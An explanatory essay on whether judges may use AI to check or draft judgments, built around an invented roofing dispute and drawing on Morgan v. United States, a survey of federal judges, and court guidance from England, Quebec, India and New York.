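# AI-Drafted Judgments and Judicial Responsibility: Where Assistance Ends and Abdication Begins

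## What a judge must do in person, and where AI has entered the work

An AI-drafted judgment is a court decision whose text is wholly or partly generated by an artificial intelligence system instead of written by the judge who signs it. These systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and produce fluent prose in response to instructions and documents. Judges in several countries now use them for tasks ranging from proofreading to composing whole rulings.

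Court authorities mostly agree that AI must not replace the judge. The Council of Europe's draft guidelines on generative AI reserve judicial power to the courts and guarantee access to a human judge. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2026) adopted a charter in January under which judges must "remain in full control of judicial procedures". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued for England and Wales in October 2026, commits the courts to AI that supports judges' decision-making rather than replacing it. These statements do not settle how much a judge must do to be in control. A judge who signs a machine's draft after a quick look can claim the same control as one who dictates every conclusion to the machine.

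Judicial responsibility is the judge's duty to decide the case personally, give the true reasons, and answer for both the decision and the reasons. Abdication is signing a decision whose issues the judge has not personally thought through, whoever or whatever wrote the text. Under these definitions, a judge can abdicate to a junior lawyer as easily as to a computer, and using a computer extensively is not necessarily abdication.

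### The parts of a judgment

A judgment is a court's decision together with the reasons given for it. American lawyers often call it an "opinion", "order" or "ruling". An invented dispute shows what goes into one. A farmer, Hale, hires a roofer, Orme, to re-roof her barn by 1 September. The contract allows him extra time for "exceptional weather". He finishes seven weeks late, and by then rain has ruined £6,400 worth of hay. It rained on nineteen days that August. Orme spent six days that month on another customer's job, and his diary does not show whether those days were wet or dry. On 24 August Hale texted him, "No rush, do it properly." She tells the court she meant the guttering, which he was fitting that afternoon. He says she was giving him more time for the whole roof.

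The judge must first make findings of fact about what Hale meant, what Orme understood, and whether he could have worked on those six days. The judge then states the law, which here is roughly that a late builder pays for the loss unless the contract excuses the delay or the customer gave up the deadline. Applying the law to the facts means deciding whether nineteen wet days are "exceptional" and whether a five-word text gives up a deadline. The order is the enforceable part, and it either requires Orme to pay £6,400 or dismisses the claim. The reasons explain each of these choices.

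Law students learn a similar scheme called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that IRAC has no step for establishing the facts, although this takes up a significant part of any trial. They also stress that a judge may not decline to answer because the matter is unclear. If the judge in Hale's case cannot tell what the message meant, the judge must apply the burden of proof, and Orme, who relies on the message, would normally lose on that point.

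The losing party is the first reader of the reasons. If Orme loses, he needs to know whether it was because of the text message or the six days elsewhere, because that determines whether an appeal is worth the money. The appeal court reads the reasons next. It usually does not hear the witnesses again, so it works from the record and the trial judge's explanation, and it gives weight to findings of fact because the trial judge was there. Later courts and litigants read the reasons to learn how the law treats casual messages about deadlines, and in common-law countries, a higher court's reasoning may bind them. Linna and Linna take the strong position that every step in a legal decision must be open to scrutiny by the parties, through the appeal courts, and by the public.

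All of these readers depend on the judgment containing the judge's real reasons. If the judge disbelieved Orme because of his manner in the witness box, but the judgment contains only reasons about rainfall, Orme will use his appeal to attack a ground that did not decide the case.

### Why nobody else may decide

American law's short statement of the rule against handing over a decision comes from a dispute about livestock. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum rates that agencies could charge for selling animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary listened to the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their arguments, and knew about the case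 only from talking to his staff.

The trial court struck those allegations. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), reversed and required the government to answer them. Chief Justice Hughes described the Secretary's duty as "akin to that of a judge" and wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Hearing includes reading, since the Court accepted written argument and said the requirements were not technical.

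Two details of the opinion matter more for AI than the famous sentence. First, the Court rejected the argument that a reviewing court need only ask whether the evidence supports the findings. Hughes reasoned that the law treats an official's findings as conclusive on the assumption that the official has addressed the evidence and conscientiously reached the conclusions it justifies. If the official has not done so, even a well-supported finding loses its claim to deference. Second, the order recited that the Secretary had given "careful consideration" to the entire record, but the Court declined to treat such recitals as conclusive. Otherwise, an official could satisfy the statute merely by claiming to have considered the evidence.

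*Morgan* concerned an administrator, and the Court rested its decision on the statute without reaching the Constitution. The case is authority about judges only by analogy, but the Court reasoned from judges to the Secretary, treating the judge's personal duty as settled and measuring the Secretary against it. In its second *Morgan* decision (1938), the Court held the rate order void because the Secretary had not provided the required full hearing.

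Under the 1936 opinion, assistants could make inquiries, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence, so long as the person deciding then considered and appraised it. Judges have long worked in much this way with law clerks, who are lawyers they employ to help with research and drafting. Clerks look up authorities, put events in order and write bench memoranda, which summarise the facts, issues and arguments before the judge decides. In many American chambers they also write the first draft of the judgment. So in practice, judges have never been required to write every sentence themselves. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that New York's court advisory committee on AI draws the same line for machines, allowing judges to delegate drafting but not judgment. How closely a machine resembles a clerk is a separate question.

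### What a language model does when it drafts

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that might come next, based on the instruction, the documents and the words already produced. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, thousands of times for a judgment of ordinary length. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which developers adjust first so that the model predicts existing writing well, and then so that it follows instructions and gives answers that people rate as good. Many recent models also generate lengthy working before the answer, which helps with hard problems. Legal products commonly also search a database for statutes and cases, supply them to the model and link to them in the output.

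The judge's instruction is part of the model's input. If the judge names a winner, the model will probably write reasons for that result. The model will still produce an outcome if it is asked for a complete judgment without being told who wins, because a complete judgment contains one.

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, does not use AI to prepare reasons, on the ground that "it does not engage in a reasoning process", a passage quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. This claim is contestable, especially now that models work through problems at length before they answer. But the case for requiring judges to decide personally does not depend on this claim. Even if a model reasons, the judge has not done that reasoning, and the duty in *Morgan* belongs to the person who decides.

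Finding facts is a further difficulty. Linna and Linna observe that more training on legal texts does not help a model establish whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time. Nor will it reveal what Hale had in mind on 24 August. A model can produce a view of her credibility from the transcript of her evidence, as an appeal judge might, but the trial judge had the advantage of watching her answer.

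### One file, two judgments

Give a model the papers in Hale's case and ask for a judgment in her favour. The central paragraph might run like this (the wording, like the dispute, is invented):

> The message of 24 August must be read in context. Mr Orme was fitting the guttering when the message arrived, so the word "it" most naturally refers to that task. A farmer with hay to store had no reason to abandon a deadline one week away. The weather that August was poor, with nineteen wet days, but not exceptional. A roofer who could work for another customer on six days could probably have worked for Ms Hale.

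Now change one word of the instruction, so that Orme wins:

> The message of 24 August set no limit, and Mr Orme took "no rush" at face value, as he was entitled to do. Ms Hale knew the deadline was a week away and did not mention it. Rain on nineteen days out of thirty-one is exceptional for work on an open roof. Mr Orme probably took the other job on days when nobody could have worked on this roof.

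Both paragraphs are faithful to the file, and neither misstates the law or invents a case. A reader who saw only one would probably think it sensible judging, and an appeal court might well let it stand. But they differ on what Hale meant and on which days were dry, the points on which somebody had to weigh the evidence and decide.

Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, has tried something close to this with real papers. She told the ABA Journal that she and her clerks uploaded a public complaint and a motion to dismiss it, then asked ChatGPT and Claude to draft the opposition. She wanted to see how litigants might use the tools. They produced advocacy for one side, not a judgment, but a request for a judgment would differ mainly in form.

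Competent barristers have always been able to argue a case both ways, as the two paragraphs above do, and judges have always been able to justify a hunch with reasons found afterwards. But a coherent judgment fitted to the details of a particular file used to require at least one legally trained person to work through that file. The judgment was therefore decent evidence that someone had reasoned about the case, though never proof that the judge had. A machine can now produce the same document in minutes without anyone having read the papers, so good written reasons no longer show that anyone reasoned. That weakens the assumption on which, according to *Morgan*, the law's respect for findings rests.

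### Five steps from checking to deciding

"Using AI" covers practices with very little in common. They can be ranked by how much the judge has decided before the AI produces any text.

1. Checking a finished text. The judge has decided the case and written the judgment. AI looks for inconsistencies, unclear wording or details that would identify someone whom the court must protect.
2. Summarising and research. AI condenses filings, builds chronologies, finds authorities or suggests questions for a hearing. The judge still has to decide, and a human being still has to write.
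3. Writing out a decision already made, or decide-first drafting. The judge settles the outcome and the main reasons, and AI turns them into prose.
4. Drafting with a proposed outcome, or draft-first use. AI produces a judgment that already names a winner. The judge reviews it, edits it, and adopts or rejects it.
5. Deciding. The machine's output settles the case, and a judge's signature, if there is one, adds nothing.

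Individual judges describe uses of AI across the lower part of the scale. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told the ABA Journal that he saw no issue with AI proofreading or editing a draft opinion, but would keep it out of decision-making. Wu interviewed Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, for the Washington Post article *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. Rodriguez feeds court filings into a tool to get a timeline that would take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour. In fields he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided. Samantha Jessner, of the Los Angeles County Superior Court, and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, also told Wu that they decide first.

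The steps overlap. Patterson described asking a tool to analyse the law on the parties' pleadings and being told that a point was, or was not, good law, so the research (step two) came with a conclusion. Decide-first drafting also varies in how much the judge decides. If a judge types only "find for Hale", the machine will supply a finding on what the text message meant, because the judgment needs one. The machine is left with only the wording if the judge first records that Hale meant the guttering, and why. Question-first drafting is an attempt to make judges record such findings first, by withholding any draft until the judge has recorded an answer to each issue on a set list. It belongs at step three, as a stricter form of decide-first drafting.

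Step five always involves abdication, while step four may or may not, depending on what the judge does with the draft. Most current disagreement is about steps three and four.

### What American federal judges report

The best available count comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey run from Northwestern University. The researchers drew a stratified random sample of 502 judges from a list of 1,738 active federal judges, taking about 29% of each group (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal). They emailed the sample a short questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) replied. A third of the sampled bankruptcy judges responded, but only six appeal judges did, too few to draw conclusions about appeal courts.

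Of the 112, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Use was mostly light: 22.4% used a tool weekly or daily, 19.6% monthly, 19.6% rarely and 38.4% never. The AI features of the legal database Westlaw were used most, ahead of ChatGPT.

The answers about tasks, which 110 judges gave, say more about judicial responsibility than the headline figure does.

| Task the judge reported | Share of judges | Place on the scale |
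|---|---|---|
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | Step one, if the text was finished |
| Legal research | 30.0% | Step two |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | Step two |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% | Step three or four |
| "Inform decisions" | 4.5% | Unclear |
| "Make decisions" | 1.8% | Step five, if meant literally |

In this sample, then, AI in federal chambers was overwhelmingly a research aid. A share of 1.8% is only two of the 110 judges, and by a standard calculation the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 6%. Nobody knows what the two judges who ticked "make decisions" meant by it. The drafting question did not ask whether the judge had decided before the draft appeared, so the survey does not separate judges who decided first from those who started with a draft, which is the distinction that matters most.

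Some judges appear to have under-reported their use of AI. When asked about tasks, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of those judges had just said that they used a listed tool, three of them weekly. Judges also had to answer on behalf of their staff, and some wrote that they did not know what their clerks did. They reported more AI research by others in chambers (39.8%) than by themselves. A third of the judges permitted AI in chambers, a fifth formally banned it and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge who allowed it for research wrote, "We make the decision. We write the opinions."

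Even step two carries risk. One respondent gave a second-hand account of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A judge who decides from such a summary has not heard the case in the *Morgan* sense, however carefully he or she writes the judgment.

Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at about nine percentage points either way for answers near 50%. That margin accounts only for chance in the sampling, and judges who were enthusiastic or worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The researchers say they cannot tell which way any such bias runs. Rodriguez, the Texas judge who drafts with AI, is a co-author, though he saw only aggregated results and responses with identifying details removed.

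Random sampling still makes this study a much better guide than the alternatives. The National Center for State Courts found that every judge in its study used generative AI, but it had picked judges known as early adopters, as Law360 notes in *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Even these judges found AI most useful for administrative work such as drafting speeches.

The survey's main omission is the state courts, where most American judges sit. Learned Hand, a start-up that builds AI for judges, told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court were using its product. In March 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a one-year pilot with the company, limited for now to certain civil motions. In Brazil, judges' use of AI is rising sharply, according to National Council of Justice figures reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara,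 mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026).

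## The view that AI may check a judgment but not write it

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, uses a language model on his judgments only after he has finished writing them. His practice illustrates the strictest position that still allows any use of AI on the text. The judge decides the outcome and writes the reasons unaided. The model may then point out possible faults, and the judge decides how to respond to each.

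Birss described his routine in an April 2026 speech to City of London lawyers, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). Once a judgment is complete, he asks a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, available to every judge in England and Wales, to identify any internal inconsistencies. He finds it "remarkably effective", though he does not always agree with it. At a trade-mark conference in May, according to Managing IP's *Tuesday at INTA* (2026), he added that its response sometimes misses his point and at other times leads him to reword a passage to make his meaning clear.

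In the invented case of Hale and her roofer, the judge might call Orme an honest witness in paragraph 12 and reject his account of the text message in paragraph 30. Copilot could flag the two as inconsistent, but the judge would still have to decide how to respond. The judge might dismiss the point, since an honest man can misread a message, or add the words "honest but mistaken". If the judge cannot reconcile the two paragraphs, the finding itself is at fault and the judge has to reconsider Orme's evidence.

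Judges also use AI to anonymise judgments, mostly in family cases. The judge writes the judgment in the normal way, the tool suggests details to remove, and the judge accepts or refuses each suggestion. Combinations of details that could identify someone are harder to spot than names. A judgment might omit a mother's name but still mention that she is the only vet on an island. Birss said that some judges had found the tool good at catching this "jigsaw identification".

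Mistakes by a checking tool do limited harm. If Copilot flags a conflict that does not exist, the judge loses a minute. If it misses one, the judgment is no worse than before, unless the judge read it less carefully because the tool was there. A mistake in an AI draft, by contrast, is already in the judgment and stays there until somebody notices it.

Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reported that Birss told the May conference that checking of this kind is "not judging the case". He said clerks and assistants can do a similar job, but the tool takes seconds. A part-time judge quoted by the legal commentator Rozenberg in *Judging AI* waits until after publication, when the answers can no longer affect the parties, to ask AI about the tone, bias and readability of judgments.

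### The test Birss drew from a ChatGPT paragraph

In 2023 Birss went beyond checking and became the first British judge known to have used AI to write part of a judgment, when he included a paragraph from ChatGPT summarising an area of law. According to Legal Cheek, he said that he took full personal responsibility for the paragraph and that ChatGPT had only done a task he was about to do himself. He knew the answer and "could recognise an answer as being acceptable". This amounts to a test under which judges may use AI only for answers they could recognise as correct.

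The test suits a summary of settled law, because any competent summary will come out much the same and a specialist can tell whether a given one is right. A quick read may not be enough, though. In a speech reported in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said that a reader can catch a citation to a non-existent case in 30 seconds, but a real judgment with an invented paragraph will survive every casual check.

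With findings of fact, however, an experienced judge could regard either of the two machine-written paragraphs in Hale's case as acceptable, although they reach opposite results. A judge can recognise a finding as acceptable without having reached it. A test that requires only recognition therefore permits draft-first use in any field the judge knows well. Birss also said that he knew the answer beforehand, and a stricter test would require that too. But even the stricter test would let a judge who had settled every finding leave all the writing to a machine.

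Either way, the test permits more AI drafting than the check-only view does, and more than Birss now seems to favour. He told the May conference that he would not expect any of his colleagues to be using AI to write their judgments. Supporters of the check-only view need a reason beyond the judge's willingness to vouch for the words, because a judge can also vouch for a machine's draft.

### What the rules allow

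The English guidance does not prohibit judges from using AI to draft judgments. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name and requires them always to read the underlying documents. It classes summarising as potentially useful, subject to checking, but advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. On legal research it comes close to Birss's test. AI may remind judges of material they "would recognise as correct", but it is a poor way to find things they cannot verify. The guidance does not list drafting a judgment as either useful or discouraged, so a judge who asked Copilot for a first draft would only have to read the papers, check the output and answer for the result.

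The October 2026 position statement from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guides the senior judges and officials who bring AI tools into the courts, and complements the 2025 guidance for individual judges. Under its principles, AI must not determine the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion", as quoted by Legal Cheek. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* adds the assessment of evidence to the list of things AI may not displace. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists the courts' pilots, which covered summaries, transcripts, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative tasks, but not writing judgments.

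These principles neither authorise nor explicitly forbid using AI to draft reasons. They plainly exclude a system that decides who wins. It is less clear whether a judge who has settled every finding may use AI to write the reasons, because that depends on whether composing them counts as "judicial reasoning". If it does, the principles forbid this; otherwise, they permit it so long as the judge approves the result. Any new use of AI, including an official drafting tool, also needs approval from a steering group chaired by the lead AI judge.

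The September 2026 guidelines of Quebec's courts let judges use generative AI to correct, revise, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse facts, assess credibility, determine the outcome or draft the reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). Less than a year earlier, the province's Superior Court had begun a pilot in which some 20 judges could use AI for draft judgments, though not for deliberation (Millán, 2025, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*). The new rules are meant particularly for the period before courts have a secure tool of their own, according to the notice announcing them, the Court of Québec's *Judges’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, so the courts may relax them in time. One lawyer has complained that the guidelines fail to explain proper use (Canadian Lawyer, 2026, *Quebec's judicial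 AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do*).

Even asking a machine to rephrase a sentence can let it influence the decision. Suppose the judge in Hale's case writes, "I am not satisfied that rain kept Mr Orme off the roof on those six days." A tool asked for plainer English might offer, "Mr Orme could have worked on those six days." The judge's sentence means only that Orme failed to prove that rain kept him off the roof, while the tool's version is a positive finding that he could have worked, which the evidence may not support. A check-only rule works best if the tool marks the sentence as hard to read and leaves the rewriting to the judge.

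Indian courts are moving in a similar direction. The High Court of Kerala's July 2025 policy for its district courts forbids judges to use AI to arrive at findings, reliefs, orders or judgments. In June 2026, a committee of the Supreme Court of India published draft regulations that would apply from that court down to trial courts and tribunals. As Chandrachud described them, they permit AI for case management, transcription, translation and research, but prohibit it for assessing a person's risk in a bail decision or a witness's credibility. They would also bar opaque systems wherever rights or liberty are at stake, and require courts to keep a register of their AI tools and a database of incidents.

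Chandrachud proposed five tests of his own in November 2026:

1. A human being decides and signs.
2. No probability score ever determines a person's liberty.
3. Litigants learn when a court has used AI in their case.
4. The technology reaches the people at the end of the queue, for instance through same-day translation of judgments into their own language.
5. The data are secure, ideally in a sovereign database with a model built in India.

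Only the first bears directly on drafting. Chandrachud would let a model find the papers, translate them and summarise them, but "the decision and the reasons for it must belong to the judge". He did not say whether reasons can belong to a judge who did not write them. Justice Vikram Nath of the Supreme Court of India was more definite in March 2026, when he called judgment writing an exclusively human function, according to LatestLaws' *AI can assist, but never replace Judicial Mind in Judgment Writing* (2026). Morocco's judicial council took a similar position in a November circular. iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules* reported that the circular limits AI to preparatory, technical and research tasks until an official system is ready.

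### Why writing might be part of deciding

Judges say a conclusion "won't write" when it seemed right after the hearing but they can't support it once they try to write the reasons. If this happens often enough, a judge who has reached a conclusion but not yet written the reasons has not finished deciding, and using AI to write them hands over part of the decision.

For example, suppose the judge in Hale's case believes Hale about the text message but thinks that Orme should still win, because nineteen wet days in August were exceptional and the contract allowed extra time for exceptional weather. When writing this down, the judge has to explain how the rain caused the delay. Orme finished seven weeks late, around 20 October. Even if the contract gave him an extra day for every wet day, he would have had only until 20 September, so the weather cannot excuse the whole delay. Orme would be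 excused for damage before that date but not after it, so the result may now depend on when the hay got wet, and perhaps nobody asked that at the trial.

A judge who had typed "find for Orme because of the weather" might never have noticed the gap, because the machine-written paragraph in Orme's favour read well. It described rain on nineteen days out of thirty-one as exceptional but did not mention the seven weeks. A human writer who gets stuck at that sentence learns something about the case. A language model can usually produce a plausible next sentence whether or not the reasoning holds, so the judge loses that warning. A capable model might well find the gap if the judge asked it to look, but that is Birss's use of it, to check a judgment that somebody else has written.

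In the US Supreme Court case *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), Justice Anthony Kennedy set out to write a judgment allowing prayers at a school graduation. He then told Justice Harry Blackmun that his draft looked quite wrong, and he wrote a judgment forbidding the prayers instead. The Court divided five to four, so his change of mind decided the case. The episode is good evidence that trying to write out the reasons for a result can reverse it, but weaker evidence that the judge must do the writing, because Kennedy might have reacted the same way to a draft by one of his clerks.

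Sundaresh Menon, the Chief Justice of Singapore, appears to accept something like this argument. In a speech of October 2026, summarised in the Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he said the case for judicial use of AI was most compelling where it acquires information, more qualified where it analyses material or proposes outcomes, and most limited where it formulates judicial reasons. If reasons only recorded a finished decision, proposing the outcome would be the greater intrusion, and the case for it would be the most limited. Menon's ranking makes sense if most of the judging happens in formulating the reasons.

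Requiring judges to write their own reasons also preserves some of the value that good written reasons have as evidence of a judge's thinking, which they lose once a machine can produce them. A court that keeps AI out of the writing can still tell the losing party that a judge had to work through the reasons to produce them. This depends on judges obeying the rule, since a reader often cannot tell from the text whether they did. But judges can at least know whether they have obeyed it, because it is easier to answer honestly whether AI generated any of the reasons than whether they thought hard enough about a draft.

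### What twelve British judges said

The closest thing to research on this argument is a focus-group study by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*. In 2025 they held three one-hour discussions with twelve serving British judges: five from the UK Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from the county court. Two researchers led each discussion, which moved from how judges work now to what AI might do. One researcher then sorted the transcripts into themes.

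One judge said that writing "the clever bit of a judgement" means thinking the result through in a human way, and that an AI system that works by prediction does not reason in the way that reaching a judgment requires. Another said that nobody else would write any part of a judgment he or she handed down. An assistant might prepare a chronology or an analysis of the cases, but the judge would read the documents and cases personally. Most of the Supreme Court judges agreed, although the practice at the US Supreme Court is different.

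The judges disagreed about which parts of a judgment to protect. The county court judge, whose main work is finding facts, put that work "very much on the human side of the boundary". On appeal the facts are usually settled, and one judge called setting them out "extremely tedious". Another judge complained that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, statutes, case law and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write all of that before the judge added the decision. Another participant wanted a short summary of the paperwork with a suggested right answer, which is close to draft-first use.

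These answers are more consistent than they first appear. A trial judge choosing between Hale's account and Orme's decides the case largely on the facts, while an appeal judge decides it on the law. In each setting, the judges wanted to keep the part in which they decide the case, and some would delegate the rest. This supports the narrower argument that judges should write the parts that decide the case, not necessarily the whole judgment.

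The study has limits as evidence. Eleven of the twelve judges sat in the High Court or above, and only one sat in the county courts, where caseloads are high and judges have little time to write. Solovey and colleagues did not attribute quotations to individuals, so readers cannot count how many judges held each view. They left the remark about "the clever bit" out of their first paper and noticed its importance only when they reread the transcripts. The remark is one judge's opinion, not a finding about judges in general.

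The judges also had personal reasons for wanting to keep writing judgments themselves. They enjoy it, and one warned that people will not take a large pay cut to become judges if the work stops being interesting. Others feared losing their skills. Some of their distrust came from trying tools that performed poorly, including Copilot, which one judge found very bad at summarising documents. That objection weakens as tools improve, but the argument that writing is part of deciding does not depend on the quality of the tool.

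The study's main limitation is that it collected opinions and did not measure whether composing reasons changes decisions. One participant imagined a trial that would give AI assistance to half the judges and then compare appeals between the two groups. Another thought it would take 500 years to gather enough data. Appeal rates would also be a crude measure, because appeal courts let many doubtful findings of fact stand. It is unknown how often judges find that they cannot justify a conclusion in writing, or how often an AI would write a justification where a judge could not.

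### Oral rulings, standard paragraphs and clerks

Judges decide many cases without writing anything. An English judge often gives judgment aloud as soon as the hearing ends, and a judge who overrules an objection may give no reasons. Nobody thinks these judges have failed to decide. The argument still holds if it is about composing reasons rather than writing them down. A judge who speaks for twenty minutes in front of the parties has to connect the rain to the seven weeks, and may get stuck there as a writer would. But rulings given without reasons show that composing reasons is not essential to every decision. Composing them is valuable because it exposes mistakes, and it exposes more in some decisions than in others.

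Judges dealing with a familiar kind of application also often paste in a statement of the legal test that other judges have used for years. The check-only view is weaker here, since no judge thinks afresh about the test each time. A model's paragraph is still not quite the same, because many lawyers and judges have read the stock version, whereas an AI system, as Birss pointed out in April, will not answer the same question in the same way every time. A court that wants help with settled law could avoid that problem by keeping a library of approved paragraphs.

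The greatest difficulty for the check-only view is American practice, in which judges have long signed judgments drafted by their law clerks. If a judge must compose the reasons in order to decide, many respected judges have spent decades failing to decide their cases, and few defenders of the view want to say so. They can reply that a good clerk who gets stuck will tell the judge that the opinion "won't write", so the judge still learns of the difficulty, whereas a model asked to write for Orme may simply do it. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. It now requires only that somebody run into the difficulty and report it to the judge, and a machine could conceivably do that too.

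Finally, some experienced judges write excellent reasons for bad hunches. Writing a judgment exposes conclusions that the judge cannot support, but a skilful writer can support most conclusions, so writing only partly protects the parties.

### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest where the judge must choose between accounts or weigh factors that point in different directions. Disputed evidence at trial is the clearest example, and the Indian draft regulations specifically give witness credibility the same kind of protection. Hard questions of law on appeal are another example, though there the argument applies more to the reasoning than to the summary of what happened. Several of the British judges thought a human should decide whether to imprison someone or take children into care, however good the machine was. This was partly because people expect a human judge to hear them,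 a reason that would apply even if writing had nothing to do with thinking.

This view has little force where the judge has nothing to work out. An unopposed request for more time needs a decision and perhaps one sentence of reasons, and one of the British judges pointed out that mistakes in such orders are reversible. The same is largely true of a debt claim that the debtor does not answer. Requiring judges to write these decisions themselves would take time they need for other work. Chandrachud put the average load of an Indian district judge at about 2,200 cases, and an hour of writing for each would take more than a full working year.

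The value of a claim is a poor guide to whether the judge needs to write the judgment. One of the British judges contrasted a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car with decisions about prison or children, and Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court has suggested that parties might accept a machine's decision only in the most minor cases. But a £500 dispute can depend entirely on whether the seller lied about the mileage. Hale's £6,400 claim would be a small claim in England, where the usual limit is £10,000, but it contains three contested findings and a gap in the dates. A judge could safely let a machine set out the contract terms and the law on late builders. This argument requires the judge to write the parts about what Hale meant by "no rush", whether Orme could have worked on the six days, and how much of the seven weeks the rain excused.

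## The view that AI may write the judgment once the judge has decided

Suppose the judge in Hale's case has worked out what "no rush" meant, how much delay the rain excused and when the hay got wet. Supporters of decide-first drafting say the judging is then over, and it matters little who writes up the conclusions. They see a decision as separate from its expression, so they think the judge must decide the case but may delegate the drafting.

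Translation is a good example of how writing a judgment can be separate from deciding it. When a court publishes a Dutch judgment in English, a translator has chosen every English word, but nobody thinks the translator decided the case. Critics who hold that writing is part of deciding will answer, correctly, that a translator starts from finished reasons, so the comparison supports AI drafting only if the AI does too.

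Supporters also argue on practical grounds that a ban on machine drafting would burden judges who have no team of clerks far more than colleagues whose clerks already write their first drafts. Judges and court administrators told Wu that the time AI saves matters most in courts without such teams.

### What New York's committee wrote

Williams's phrase about delegating drafting but not judgment is a summary of advice to New York judges, but the advice itself is more cautious. It appears in an appendix to the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), written by an advisory committee of more than forty judges, lawyers, academics and officials. The committee forbids judges to delegate decision-making. It allows them "assistance with drafting or editing" from approved AI tools, provided it does not "obscure or usurp" the judge's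 authorship or legal analysis.

Someone who gets assistance with drafting is still drafting. A judge could leave all the writing to AI under Williams's phrase, but under the committee's wording would have to explain what part they still had in writing the judgment.

The committee reasons from the state's existing rules of judicial conduct, which require judges to be faithful to the law and protect the independence of the courts. It concludes that judges must decide only on the record, the law and their own analysis, and must not substitute AI text for their own reasoning. It also cites a rule that allows a New York judge to consult a disinterested legal expert only if the parties learn who the expert is, receive a copy of any written advice and get a chance to respond.

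Although the committee does not call a chatbot an expert, a judge who types "claimant wins" and gets back a legal argument that neither side made has received something very like expert advice, which the parties have had no chance to answer. This problem does not arise if the judge drew the argument from what the parties said and gave it to the chatbot. The committee's reasoning therefore best supports having AI draft the judgment after the decision when the judge supplies the reasons as well as the outcome.

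Its conditions are mostly practical. Judges remain solely responsible for their decisions and must review all AI text for accuracy and neutrality. They must confirm, without relying on an AI tool, that cited cases exist. They must also complete training, use only approved AI products and keep confidential material out of public ones.

The condition about approved products causes a problem because the two that the committee names from the initial approved list, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot Chat, are general-purpose programs. The court system's interim policy of October 2025 describes such programs as unsuitable for legal writing because they may invent citations and analysis. Approval means only that a product is technologically safe. A New York judge can therefore find in one report both permission to draft with approved products and a warning against using the two it names for that purpose.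 The appendix also has modest authority. It offers recommendations, and the state's Advisory Committee on Judicial Ethics, which advises judges on specific questions, took no part in writing it.

### How Judge Rodriguez drafts

Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, uses AI well before he decides. He told Wu that if an employer asked him to end an age-discrimination case without a trial, he would upload everything and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. Before a hearing, he may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. After he decides, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling if he knows the field well. He says that he does his own preparation and that the tool is "an extra set of eyes".

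In this routine, "deciding first" means deciding before the judgment is drafted but after AI has been used on the case. If the tool overlooks a discriminatory remark on page 900 of the evidence, Rodriguez might decide without knowing about it, and an accurate write-up of his decision would repeat the omission.

Rodriguez (2025) wrote in *Judicature* that he did not use generative AI to draft the orders he filed and would not do so at that time. He had, however, tested it on one of his own cases, a challenge to a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. After publishing his own ruling on the free-speech claims, he gave the trial record, without that ruling, to Merlin, a document-search product that ran on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He asked it for a legal opinion on one claim, which concerned a restriction on paid canvassers who talk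 to voters in the presence of a postal ballot.

Merlin produced twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. Some of the rest discussed parties the court had already dismissed from the case. The plaintiffs wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, and the defendants argued for a looser one. Merlin correctly applied strict scrutiny, as Rodriguez had, but Rodriguez suspected that it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs.

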